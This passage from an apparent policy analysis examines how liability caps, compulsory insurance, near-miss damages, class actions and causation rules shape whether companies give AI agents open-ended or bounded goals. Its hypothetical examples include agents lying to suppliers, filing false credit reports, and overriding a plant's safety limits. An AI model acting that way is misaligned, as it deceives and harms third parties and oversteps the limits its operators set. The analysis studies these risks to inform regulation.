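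A cap on the developer's liability usually leaves more of the cost with the deployer. If the supplier sues the manufacturer instead and wins $2 million, the manufacturer may blame the model for lying. But a $30,000 cap would leave the manufacturer to bear at least $1.97 million itself. The manufacturer would have more reason to narrow the agent's goal, but the developer would have less reason to train the model not to lie. If the manufacturer can't pay, the cap also prevents it from passing most of the claim on to the developer, which can. The supplier would then have to prove its own case against the developer.

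### Compulsory insurance

A company with few assets is also unlikely to buy enough insurance. Shavell notes that if someone with $30,000 insures against a liability of $100,000, seven tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. The manufacturer with $500,000 would spend three quarters of its premium protecting suppliers. Customers sometimes insist on insurance anyway. According to Trout, developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large companies. But a supplier that depends on a manufacturer for orders may not be able to demand the same.

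Governments already make drivers, employers and transporters of hazardous waste carry insurance. Shavell's 2005 article shows how this changes their incentives. Someone with $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000 in damages. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm of $10,000. If the insurer can see how careful they are, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500 in premium, compared with $100 in expected damages without insurance.

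In the purchasing example, an insurer that could tell the two goals apart would charge at least $60,000 a year to cover the open-ended goal in full and $20,000 for the fixed task. Even a manufacturer with almost no assets would then choose the fixed task, provided it could pay the premium out of its profits.

If the insurer can't tell open-ended goals from fixed tasks, compulsory insurance can push companies towards open-ended goals. A strictly liable manufacturer with $1.5 million and no insurance nets $135,000 from the open-ended goal and $145,000 from the fixed task, so it chooses the fixed task. With full cover at the same premium for both, the open-ended goal is worth $20,000 more, so the manufacturer switches. The premium would still discourage companies from running agents worth less than it, so compulsory insurance might reduce the number of agents without narrowing their goals.

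A law could instead require every deployer to hold a minimum amount of assets. This wouldn't weaken the incentive to be careful, but it would exclude small companies whose agents do more good than harm. Shavell thinks businesses that harm strangers should generally carry full insurance if insurers can observe how careful they are, because the businesses can borrow against their profits to pay the premium. If insurers can't observe this, he thinks a minimum-assets rule may be better. The choice between the two rules for AI agents therefore depends on whether insurers can verify an agent's goal.

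Trout would require only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophes. Existing policies almost always exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. He would encourage developers to form a specialist insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and would forbid them to rely on an insurer owned by a single developer. He sees much less need to intervene over small, frequent accidents and those that mainly harm customers, because customers avoid unreliable products.

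If Ramakrishnan's developer had to buy $20 billion of cover at a fair price that reflected its safety regime, it would in effect have $25 billion at stake. Under strict liability, its total expected costs would be $260 million with the basic regime, $175 million with the advanced one and $225 million with the comprehensive one. It would therefore move up to the advanced regime, but not to the comprehensive one, which is best for society.

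### Punitive damages for near misses

Insurance can't close the rest of the gap if the possible harm is too large for anyone to insure. According to Trout and colleagues, Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier, after near misses, which are incidents that do little damage but show that a catastrophe could have happened. Weil would expand punitive damages so that the company responsible for a near miss also pays for the larger loss it risked.

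Suppose, for example, that Ramakrishnan's developer has 50 near misses for every catastrophe. The chance of a near miss is then 50% with the basic regime, 25% with the advanced one and 5% with the comprehensive one. If a court awarded $4 billion for each near miss, one fiftieth of $200 billion, the developer's expected cost would match society's, at $2,010 million with the basic regime, $1,050 million with the advanced one and $400 million with the comprehensive one. The developer would choose the comprehensive regime, even though it could never pay for an actual catastrophe.

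The method works only if near misses are common enough. If there were ten near misses for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $20 billion, and the developer couldn't pay that either. A court would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was and how much harm it would have done. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, it would have to decide how likely agents like OpenAI's were to break into something more dangerous, such as a power grid. Developers would also have a strong reason to keep near misses secret, which would make Ramakrishnan's disclosure problem worse.

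Near-miss damages would probably do little to restrain purchasing agents, since a forged quote is rarely a sign that a catastrophe was close. They might matter more for an agent that runs a chemical plant. If an agent trying to maximise output overrode a safety limit and a worker suffered minor burns, the award would reflect the explosion that could have followed. The plant's owner would then have a reason to set a production target at which the agent stops, or to block the agent from changing safety limits.

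### Industry pools and government backstops

Another way to increase the money at stake is to make developers liable for one another's damages. Under the *residual liability* that Trout and colleagues describe, the rest of the industry pays what a bankrupt company can't. If five developers had $5 billion each, a catastrophe caused by one of them would cost the other four up to $20 billion. The four would therefore want that developer to adopt at least the advanced regime, which costs $40 million more than the basic one and reduces their expected losses by $100 million. But they could insist on this only if they could inspect its work.

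An insurer that the developers own jointly could do the inspecting. Trout and colleagues cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is owned by American nuclear operators and has been critical to the industry's success in regulating itself. Such an insurer could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. It might require members to build stopping points into their agents if it concluded that open-ended goals made catastrophes more likely.

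American nuclear power also has a wider scheme for paying victims, under the Price-Anderson Act. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, nuclear operators collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that. Trout and colleagues credit the scheme with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market, and report that it has made the government a modest profit. They suggest a similar scheme for AI catastrophes, and also that strict liability could fall on a single party, with a statute shielding everyone else in the supply chain from victims' claims. That party could generally still recover money from the others by contract, so a developer that was solely liable could ask deployers to share the cost of open-ended use.

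A *backstop* is a government promise to pay losses above a certain level. It can weaken companies' incentives, and Trout and colleagues point to evidence that this happened with the terrorism insurance programme that the United States created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call that programme a straight subsidy. But governments tend to help after a disaster whether or not they promised to, so companies may already expect a rescue. A formal promise at least lets the government demand security measures or payment in return.

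How much a free backstop weakens the developer's incentives depends on the level of losses at which it starts. If it covers only losses above the $25 billion that Ramakrishnan's developer and its insurer could pay, it compensates victims without directly changing the developer's choice of safety regime, because the developer would not have paid those losses anyway. If it starts at $2 billion, it covers losses that the developer and insurer would otherwise have paid. The developer's total costs become $30 million for the basic regime, $60 million for the advanced one and $202 million for the comprehensive one, so it goes back to the basic regime.

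Trout has proposed that the government charge for this protection according to the risk. A fair premium for the $175 billion above the private cover would be $1.75 billion with the basic regime, $875 million with the advanced one and $175 million with the comprehensive one. The developer's total costs would then equal the cost of its choice to society, so it would pick the comprehensive regime. The premium would favour bounded agents only if officials could estimate how much a stopping point reduces the risk of a catastrophe. They would have even fewer past losses to learn from than private insurers do.

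## Harm spread thinly and harm that cannot be traced to the goal

A catastrophe can cost more than any company can pay. An agent can also do a lot of harm in amounts too small for anyone to sue over, and then its owner's money and insurance hardly matter.

Suppose a large manufacturer buys from 4,000 small suppliers, each of which sells it $2,500 of parts a month, and tells its agent to "reduce our supplier costs". As contracts come up for renewal, the agent talks every supplier into waiting 60 days for payment instead of 30. The manufacturer then owes each supplier $2,500 more at any given time. If each supplier has to borrow this at 12% a year, it loses $300 a year. The manufacturer can borrow at 5%, so it gains $125 a year from each supplier. In total, the suppliers lose $1.2 million a year and the manufacturer gains $500,000.

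### Why small losses rarely become claims

Suppose the agent succeeded partly by falsely telling suppliers that most of the others had already agreed. A supplier could discover this only by asking its competitors. Even if it did, a lawyer might charge more than $300 just to read the contract, and American courts don't usually make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. By suing, the supplier could also lose a customer worth $30,000 a year. Hardly any of the 4,000 suppliers would sue, so liability would give the manufacturer little reason to narrow the agent's goal.

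A *class action*, in which a few claimants sue for everyone with the same complaint, makes such claims worth bringing. A year's losses come to $1.2 million, so a lawyer working for a third of the award could earn $400,000. The manufacturer gains $500,000 from the longer payment terms, so they would be unprofitable if its chance of having to pay the $1.2 million in damages were above about 42%.

But class actions work best when the defendant treated everybody alike. American federal courts generally allow a class action for damages only if the questions that claimants share outweigh the individual ones. A human purchasing department might send all 4,000 suppliers the same letter, whereas an agent can write a different message to each at almost no cost. The agent's log would make these messages easy to find, but a court might still have to ask what each one said, whether it was false and whether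 the supplier believed it.

The contract may also rule out a class action by requiring each supplier to arbitrate alone. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), the US Supreme Court enforced such a clause against small merchants, who had argued that proving a claim individually would cost more than any of them could recover.

### Losses that are only financial

A class action also can't give its members a right that none of them has individually. In 2019 the California Supreme Court considered a four-month leak from a gas storage facility outside Los Angeles, which had driven away local businesses' customers. The class included over 400 small businesses, according to their lawyers' account in Public Justice's *Southern California Gas Company v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*. None of them alleged injury or property damage, and the court unanimously held in *Southern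 California Gas Leak Cases*, written by Justice Cuéllar, that they couldn't recover their lost income in negligence.

The main reason for this rule is that financial losses spread. A restaurant without customers buys less from its bakery, which buys less flour, and there is no obvious place for liability to stop. The court called the rule the "least-worst" one, as quoted in Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court caps gas company's liability for Aliso Canyon leak* (2019), and didn't claim that it was fair to everybody.

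Lawyers call a financial loss *pure economic loss* when it doesn't follow from damage to the claimant's own body or property. If the manufacturer's agent crowds the loading bay and a forklift wrecks a supplier's truck, the supplier can seek compensation for the truck and for the work it misses while the truck is out of use. Another company that had only arranged to use the truck usually can't seek compensation for its losses. Ramakrishnan cites *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), in which a dry dock carelessly dropped a steamboat's propeller. The dock wasn't liable for money that a third party lost through its contract with the boat's owner.

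An agent that works on prices, payment terms and orders rarely injures anyone or damages property, so nearly all the harm it does is purely financial. The 4,000 suppliers are better placed than most victims, because they have contracts with the manufacturer and might have a claim for misrepresentation. A haulier that loses work when the suppliers cut back has no such claim. A company whose bid the agent carelessly misread has none either, unless it can show a special relationship with the manufacturer.

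Some of these people might have claims under English law for deliberate interference with business or breaches of competition law. But the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms doesn't deal with either, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

The law has some reason to ignore these losses. The suppliers lose $1.2 million, but the manufacturer gains $500,000 of that, so society as a whole loses only $700,000. If the agent had simply negotiated lower prices, the suppliers' whole loss would have been the manufacturer's gain. A rule that made companies pay for every dollar their suppliers lost would discourage ordinary bargaining by people as well as by agents. The stronger complaint about a rule that ignores these losses is that it can also leave victims of careless mistakes with nothing, even when the mistakes cost far more than anybody gains.

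### Whether a bounded agent would have done the same

Even a victim who has a right to sue, perhaps because the agent damaged their property, must still normally satisfy the *but-for test* to win in negligence. The test asks whether the harm would have happened anyway if the defendant had behaved properly. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the taskforce considers this test generally flexible enough for AI.

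A victim who claims that the manufacturer was careless to give its agent an open-ended goal has to show both that the agent did the damage and that a bounded agent with the same permissions wouldn't have. Some scholars call this *tortious-aspect causation*, because the careless aspect of the defendant's conduct must have caused the harm.

The answer depends on which bounded agent the court imagines. An agent that only reconciled invoices would never have scheduled a delivery, so it couldn't have caused a forklift accident. An agent told to "cut unloading costs by 5% and stop" might have caused the same accident in its first week. The victim will propose the invoice agent as the comparison, and the manufacturer will propose the cost-cutting one. Ramakrishnan sees a similar problem in judging an agent by the average performance of comparable agents. A court could compare it with agents that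 have the same architecture, use the same amount of computing or do the same kind of job. He finds no principled way to choose among these.

Even when everyone agrees on the comparison, the only evidence may be averages. Suppose bounded agents cause 2 harms a year per 1,000 deployments and open-ended agents with the same permissions cause 3 (these rates are invented). Two of the three harms would have happened with bounded goals too. Nobody can tell which harm the open-ended goal caused, so for each victim the probability that the goal made the difference is one third. Courts normally require a probability above one half, so every claim that must prove the goal's role fails.

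If open-ended agents cause 5 harms per 1,000 deployments instead, the goal explains three in five. Every such claim then succeeds, including two by victims who would have suffered the harm anyway. If *b* is the rate for bounded agents and *o* the rate for open-ended ones, the goal's share is

*(o − b) ÷ o*

This exceeds one half only if *o* is more than twice *b*. A company whose open-ended agents cause 3.9 harms per 1,000 deployments would pay nothing for its choice of goal, while one whose agents cause 4.1 would pay for all the harms. Negligence law would therefore encourage companies to bring the risk of very dangerous open-ended agents below the threshold, but not to give up the open-ended goal after that.

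Careless permissions can even protect a company from claims about its agent's goal. Suppose that unnecessarily wide permissions add 2 harms per 1,000 deployments whatever the goal is. The rate then rises from 2 to 4 with a bounded goal and from 5 to 7 with an unbounded one. The unbounded goal now accounts for only three harms in seven, so a claim based on it fails. The permissions account for two in seven, so a claim based on them alone fails too. The victim should argue that the company was careless about both, because the two mistakes together account for five harms in seven. An agent with a bounded goal and narrow permissions would have caused only the other two.

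Re-running the incident might give better evidence than an average. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that replays what a group of agents did with one command removed, to see whether the bad outcome still happens. An expert could adapt this by replacing the open-ended goal with a bounded one. If the same accident still happened in 20 of 100 replays, there would be about an 80% chance that the open-ended goal had made the difference. But a replay is exact only if the expert can run the same model under identical conditions. For a commercial model on the developer's servers, Du and Chen would rely on repeated runs and a statistical estimate. A replay of the manufacturer's negotiations would also have to simulate suppliers' replies to different messages.

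### Proportional liability

Courts could avoid the threshold through *proportional liability*, which scales each award to the probability that the carelessness caused the harm. Damages for the loss of a chance work the same way. If each harm costs $100,000 and open-ended agents cause 3 such harms per 1,000 deployments, each victim would receive about $33,000, for a total of $100,000. At 5 per 1,000, each would receive $60,000, for a total of $300,000. In both cases, the total equals the cost of the extra harm from the open-ended goal.

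American courts did something similar for victims of DES, a drug once prescribed to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Many companies had made it, and the daughters usually couldn't prove whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Victims of an open-ended agent may have a different problem, because they may know exactly whose agent harmed them and be unsure only whether its goal contributed to the harm.

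Critics object that proportional liability pays the wrong people. At 3 per 1,000, the one victim harmed by the goal receives $67,000 too little, and the two others receive $33,000 each that the company doesn't owe them. These errors total about $133,000. Under the ordinary rule, the only error is the $100,000 that the first victim doesn't receive. At 5 per 1,000, the errors total $240,000 under proportional liability and $200,000 under the ordinary rule.

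Proportional liability also requires more precise evidence. When the harm rate is 5 per 1,000, a court applying the ordinary rule needs to know only that bounded agents cause fewer than 2.5 harms per 1,000. To award proportional damages, it has to decide whether they cause 1 or 2, because each award would be $80,000 if they cause 1 and $60,000 if they cause 2. Many weak claims that nobody would bring today would also become worth bringing, which would add expense for the courts and both sides.

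These are good objections if the aim is to compensate the right victims cheaply. They matter less for a company's choice of goal, because the company responds to the total it expects to pay. Proportional liability makes that total correct in both cases, provided the court's estimates are accurate on average.

### Ramakrishnan on causal uncertainty

Weil thinks one reason to prefer strict liability is that negligence requires proof of tortious-aspect causation, meaning that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. If a developer carelessly skips a safety test and its model then gives somebody dangerous advice, the victim has to prove that the test would have prevented the injury. This is hard to prove because the developer might have released the model even after running the test, and the model's inner workings are too opaque to show whether the test would have made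 a difference.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole group of plausible claims. For example, when a company fails to warn about a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient developed a fatal lung disease after taking twice the maximum dose of a drug, and nobody could be sure that she would have avoided the disease on the correct dose. Judge Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it.

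On this reasoning, a victim could win even if the open-ended goal accounts for only one in three such harms. The victim would have to show that giving the agent that goal was careless because it made accidents like this one more likely. Juries may also be sympathetic, since they usually decide carelessness and causation together and announce only who won. Ramakrishnan points out that strong evidence of carelessness therefore often makes up for weak evidence of causation.

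Most of his examples involve death or serious illness, though. In one, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain didn't turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Judges may be less willing to relax the rules for a company that lost $100,000 of stock.

### Strict liability without proof of the goal's role

Under strict liability, the victim has to show only that the agent caused the harm. The court does not have to estimate how often a bounded agent would have caused the same harm. A company with 1,000 bounded agents pays for 2 harms a year, and one with 1,000 open-ended agents pays for 3 or 5. The second company pays for the extra harm because it faces more claims in total.

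The table shows how much more a deployer would expect to pay each year for an open-ended agent than for a bounded one. It assumes that each harm costs $100,000, that every victim sues, and that courts consider the open-ended goal careless and the bounded one careful.

| | 3 harms per 1,000 | 5 harms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harm from the open-ended goal | $100 | $300 |
| Extra cost under negligence with the ordinary standard of proof | $0 | $500 |
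| Extra cost under negligence with proportional liability | $100 | $300 |
| Extra cost under negligence if courts always infer causation | $300 | $500 |
| Extra cost under strict liability | $100 | $300 |

Under both strict and proportional liability, choosing an unbounded agent over a bounded one increases a deployer's liability by exactly the extra harm, but strict liability requires no statistics. The incentive to choose bounded goals is strongest when courts always infer causation, because a careless deployer then also pays for harm that a bounded agent would have done.

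A company with one agent may go for decades without a claim, so it will notice the difference only if it estimates the risk itself or its insurer charges for it. All these amounts shrink when victims don't sue. If only one in ten sues, strict liability adds $10 or $30 to the cost of an open-ended agent. In the case of the 4,000 suppliers with losses of $300, it would add almost nothing.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that strict liability would completely remove the uncertainty about causation. In a case about a cyberattack or a suicide, it may be unclear whether the AI made any difference. He suspects that judges would then either let evidence of carelessness influence them without admitting it, or dismiss more cases for lack of proof.

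### Several agents and one loss

An open-ended agent can divide its work among other agents. In an example by Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates several more agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The manufacturer's agent could likewise create an agent whose only task is to get 60-day terms from 40 named suppliers. The new agent is bounded, and a court that looked only at its instruction would miss the open-ended goal behind it. The diagram of causes that Mukherjee and Chang propose would include both agents.

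The but-for test can fail when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose three manufacturers' agents each falsely report to a credit agency that a supplier delivers late, hoping to improve their bargaining position. Any two reports are enough to make the bank cancel the supplier's loan, and the supplier loses $900,000. If any one report had not been made, the other two would still have caused the loss, so none of the three passes the test. For the same reason, no manufacturer could have prevented the loss by giving its own agent a bounded goal.

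One way the law gets round this is to ask whether each report was a necessary part of some combination that was enough to cause the harm. Each of the three was, because any two were enough but one alone was not. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the UK taskforce sees no reason why English courts couldn't use alternatives to the but-for test for AI harms involving several contributors.

Du and Chen use a related test to grade each party's responsibility from 0 to 1. Each of the three manufacturers would score one half, because saving the supplier would require removing two reports. The scores add up to one and a half, so a court couldn't use them to divide the damages. If each manufacturer paid half of the $900,000, the supplier would receive $1.35 million.

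American states divide damages differently. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer one 98%. Under *several liability*, the rich defendant pays only $1,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. Joint and several liability would help the ruined supplier if two of the three manufacturers couldn't pay.

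Nguyen and colleagues also asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. When they learned that a system can't legally be at fault, they moved that blame to the victim or the person using the AI in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured it. A company that gave its agent an open-ended goal would pay more if jurors moved the blame to the user, and less if they moved it to the victim. The participants judged short written scenarios, so real jurors who hear both sides might behave differently. To protect victims, Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI.

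Both ways of dividing damages require somebody to be at fault. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because a group of agents can behave in ways that none of them does alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) compares this with company law, which holds the firm responsible for what its employees do together. The comparison works well for a manufacturer with twenty agents of its own, but agents from three competing manufacturers have no common owner to sue. *Acting with AI* mentions an American rule that makes people liable for harm they cause under a common plan, but the three agents in the example never agreed on a plan.

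It may also be hard to establish which agents influenced which. Du and Chen report that the best earlier methods identified the agent responsible for a failure only 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2%. Their own system did much better in tests, but it assumes that agents influence one another only through messages in a shared, tamper-evident record. Competing manufacturers are unlikely to keep such a record together, and their agents could influence one another without exchanging messages, for instance by reacting to the same fall in a supplier's credit score.

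## Whether the added cost is large enough to change the choice of design

A deployer escapes part of the cost of its open-ended agent whenever victims have no claim, can't prove one or can't collect. These gaps multiply. Suppose an open-ended agent causes $1 million more harm to outsiders each year than a bounded one would (the figures here are again invented). The law compensates half of this harm. Victims bring successful claims for 40% of what the law covers, and the deployer pays 80% of what courts award. Its expected extra cost is then

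*$1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = $160,000*

None of the three shares is very low, but together they leave the deployer paying for only 16% of the extra harm. It will choose the bounded agent only if the open-ended one brings in less than $160,000 of extra profit. In the earlier example, the manufacturer gained $20,000 from the open-ended goal and caused another $40,000 of harm. If it expected to pay for 16% of that harm, or $6,400, it would keep the goal.

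### Which share would have to change

If the extra profit is $250,000, the deployer is $90,000 better off with the open-ended agent, although society loses $750,000. The table shows how much one share would have to change, with the others held fixed, to reverse the choice.

| Share | Assumed value | Value needed to reverse the choice | Deployer's cost if the share were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that the law compensates | 50% | 78% | $320,000 |
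| Compensable harm that leads to a successful claim | 40% | 63% | $400,000 |
| Awards that the deployer pays | 80% | Impossible | $200,000 |

With these figures, a rule that guaranteed payment, such as compulsory insurance, would not be enough alone. Letting suppliers recover purely financial losses might be enough, and so might making claims easier to prove. If the extra profit were above $400,000, no single reform would be enough. But several modest reforms that together raised each share by a quarter, to 62.5%, 50% and 100%, would almost double the deployer's cost, to $312,500.

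Multiplying averages can also overstate the cost, because the harms that victims sue over are often the ones a company can't pay for in full. Suppose half of the compensable harm consists of small losses, of which 10% lead to successful claims that the deployer pays in full. The other half consists of large losses, of which 70% lead to successful claims, but the deployer can pay only 60% of those awards. The averages are still 40% for successful claims and 80% for payment, but the deployer's expected cost is $130,000, not the $160,000 that multiplying the averages gives.

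Other costs have the opposite effect. A company pays its lawyers even when it wins, and may lose customers after a scandal that never reaches court. If the open-ended agent added $90,000 a year in such costs, the company would have no reason to prefer it. But if the company is insured and its premium doesn't depend on the agent's goal, most of the $160,000 won't affect its choice.

### Suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers

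Nobody has measured these shares for AI agents, but economists have studied how companies in other industries responded to changes in liability. In 1990 Vitek, then the leading American producer of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after widespread problems with such implants. Many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt in this period, and patients sued its suppliers too. Companies that sold materials for any kind of implant became worried, and many stopped selling them.

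Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on new devices by comparing American patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline came from patients losing interest in implants.

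The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not decline significantly. Galasso and Luo explain that implants were a small part of these companies' business, so they could give up the sales without losing much. The developer of a general-purpose model might be in a similar position. If it earned $50,000 a year from the manufacturer's open-ended agent and faced $160,000 in damages, it would lose money on the sale, though the same damages wouldn't deter a manufacturer that gained $250,000.

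The developer could raise its price instead, since the manufacturer could afford to pay more. Galasso and Luo think suppliers are more likely to withdraw if harms are hard to predict and many of their customers are small companies that a large claim would bankrupt. They name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen.

Withdrawal is a crude way to make products safer. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from fewer failures. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover four to five years later. An AI developer that feared lawsuits might similarly refuse to serve whole industries, including customers who wanted only an agent to process invoices.

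Liability doesn't always discourage new products, however. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more on research. Galasso and Luo's own earlier work found fewer medical device patents in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to demand safer equipment. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they found that lawsuits over a type of medical device reduced the number of new products of that type but also seemed to lead companies to develop safer ones. This shift towards safer products is closer to what advocates of liability want from AI companies. But patients with failed implants have physical injuries and know which device they received, so they can probably win claims for more of their harm than suppliers misled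 by an agent can.

### Small aircraft after 1994

People in the United States could once sue the maker of a small aircraft over an accident that happened decades after the aircraft was built. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most such claims once an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats reached the age of 18. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) cites government figures showing that lawsuits against typical manufacturers fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small aircraft because of liability, and started again soon after the Act. The economy was also growing at the time, so the Act may not explain all of the recovery in production.

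Helland and Tabarrok used the age limit to study owners and pilots. A manufacturer can do little to change an aircraft's design when it turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age probably comes from how people fly it. They analysed a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. Because accidents are rare, they included extra aircraft that had been in accidents.

Accidents became about 13.6% less likely once owners lost the right to sue, according to the published version of the study, as reported in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). The study attributed most of the decline to modest changes in how much people flew and what kind of flying they did. Owners flew the exempt aircraft less often, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

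This is direct evidence that people reduce their activity when they bear more of the loss, as Shavell's model predicts. It also supports the worry about moving liability from deployers to developers, since the owners had flown more, and less carefully, when they could hope to recover damages from the manufacturer. But a pilot has a strong reason to avoid crashes under any liability rule. An AI developer has much less reason to avoid harming other companies through its agent, so its response could depend far more on what it expects to pay.

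### Factories, vaccines and passwords

Insurance seems to have changed workplaces more than either of these cases would suggest. Trout and colleagues report that American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after reforms early in the century clarified employers' liability and made workers' compensation insurance compulsory. They attribute some of the fall to insurers' inspectors and safety engineers, along with better technology. All three shares in the calculation are likely to be high here, because injured workers know they are hurt and whom to claim from, and workers' compensation pays without proof of fault. But factories achieved the improvement by operating more safely rather than by setting less ambitious production targets.

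The evidence on vaccines is harder to use. Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some vaccines off the market, and in 1986 Congress created a separate compensation scheme for injuries from childhood vaccines. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by Finkelstein, which found that three policies intended to increase the use of existing vaccines were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. This suggests vaccine makers respond strongly to expected profit, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of liability or show how lawsuits influenced makers before 1986.

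Insurers could make stopping points a condition of cover, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication. A condition can influence a company more than a higher premium does, because the company risks losing its whole policy. Suppose the manufacturer's liability policy is worth $300,000 a year to it beyond the premium, because large customers won't buy from an uninsured supplier. If every insurer required its agents to have stopping points, the manufacturer would give up the $250,000 of extra profit to keep its policy.

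Multi-factor authentication was easier to demand, though, because it costs little and restricts who can log in rather than what the company is trying to achieve. Insurers still took a long time to agree on it, according to Trout and colleagues. Competition would be an even bigger obstacle to a stopping point that cost customers $250,000 a year.

### What companies using AI report

Trout and colleagues argue that companies are already holding back on AI because they worry about losses. Their evidence includes the survey mentioned earlier, in which about 60% of business leaders had "intentionally slowed implementation" of AI for fear of errors. They link this fear to the survey's finding that over 90% want insurance designed for this kind of AI.

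The 60% figure comes from *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026), a World Economic Forum article by a managing director of the consulting firm BCG. It refers only to chief executives, of whom BCG surveyed 640. BCG's slides on the survey, *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), give the wording of many questions but not this one, so "slowed" could mean anything from an extra week of testing to shelving a project.

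The figure is weak evidence that liability or insurance affects companies' choices, because the executives said they were concerned about errors and malfunctions, which hurt the company as well as outsiders. When BCG asked its whole sample of 2,360 executives for their top three concerns about AI, 53% chose data privacy and cybersecurity, 41% a lack of control or understanding of AI's decisions, 39% regulation or compliance, and 38% technological failure. Lawsuits and insurance aren't among the concerns on the slide, although some respondents may have had lawsuits in mind when they chose regulation or privacy.

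More than half of executives may say they are slowing adoption of whatever kind of AI they are asked about. RTInsights' *Deloitte Survey Surfaces AI Conflictions* describes an older Deloitte survey in which 56% of respondents said their organisation was slowing its adoption of AI because of emerging risks.

Executives also face strong pressure to adopt AI faster. Respondents to the BCG survey expected to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026, roughly twice the previous year's share, and only 6% planned to pull back if the investment didn't pay off within a year. Half of the chief executives thought their job depended on getting AI right. In another BCG survey, 61% of chief executives said their boards were pushing AI too fast, according to The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI*. A chief executive who fears losing their job this year over slow progress may not worry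 much about an expected $160,000 in damages several years from now.

The evidence on insurance concerns what companies would like to buy. Trout and colleagues cite a report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, in which over two thirds of business leaders would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated cover of generative AI. That doesn't show whether they would limit an agent to get such cover, or are waiting for it before they deploy one. A survey by the software company PagerDuty is more direct evidence of legal worries. TechRadar's *Nearly all execs have major concerns about using AI* reports that 51% of the executives surveyed were uneasy about legal and copyright issues. But the survey covered generative AI in general, and 64% said most or all of their departments were already using AI.

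Hospitals might be expected to react most strongly to the added cost, since their mistakes injure people and patients often sue. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025) reports that health system leaders surveyed in November 2025 considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes clinical work and preferred AI that supports clinicians. They cited accuracy and patient safety, and their preferred solution was human oversight rather than narrower goals.

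None of these surveys identifies a company that gave an agent a narrower goal because of a possible lawsuit or an insurer's terms, and there seems to be no well-documented case elsewhere. Such cases may exist, since companies have little reason to publicise these decisions. But for now, the claim that liability and insurance lead companies to choose bounded agents rests on theory and on evidence from other industries.

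### Cheaper ways to reduce the cost

Even a deployer that bears the cost can reduce it without changing the agent's goal. Suppose a new law makes all the extra harm compensable, so the deployer in the first example expects to pay for 32% of it. The open-ended agent without safeguards would then be less profitable than the bounded one. The table compares it with four alternatives. The figures are differences from the bounded agent, in thousands of dollars a year.

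| Choice | Extra profit | Extra harm | Extra damages paid | Net gain to deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, no safeguards | 250 | 1,000 | 320 | −70 |
| Open-ended, narrower permissions | 200 | 400 | 128 | 72 |
| Open-ended, a manager approves each contract | 180 | 300 | 96 | 84 |
| Open-ended, developer agrees to bear half the damages | 250 | 1,000 | 160 | 90 |
| Open-ended, no insurance, so the deployer can pay only half of each award | 250 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
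| Bounded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four alternatives leave the goal open-ended, and the deployer prefers any of them to the bounded agent. Approvals and narrower permissions reduce the harm, while the contract and going without insurance reduce only what the deployer pays. The contract is the most profitable choice in this example.

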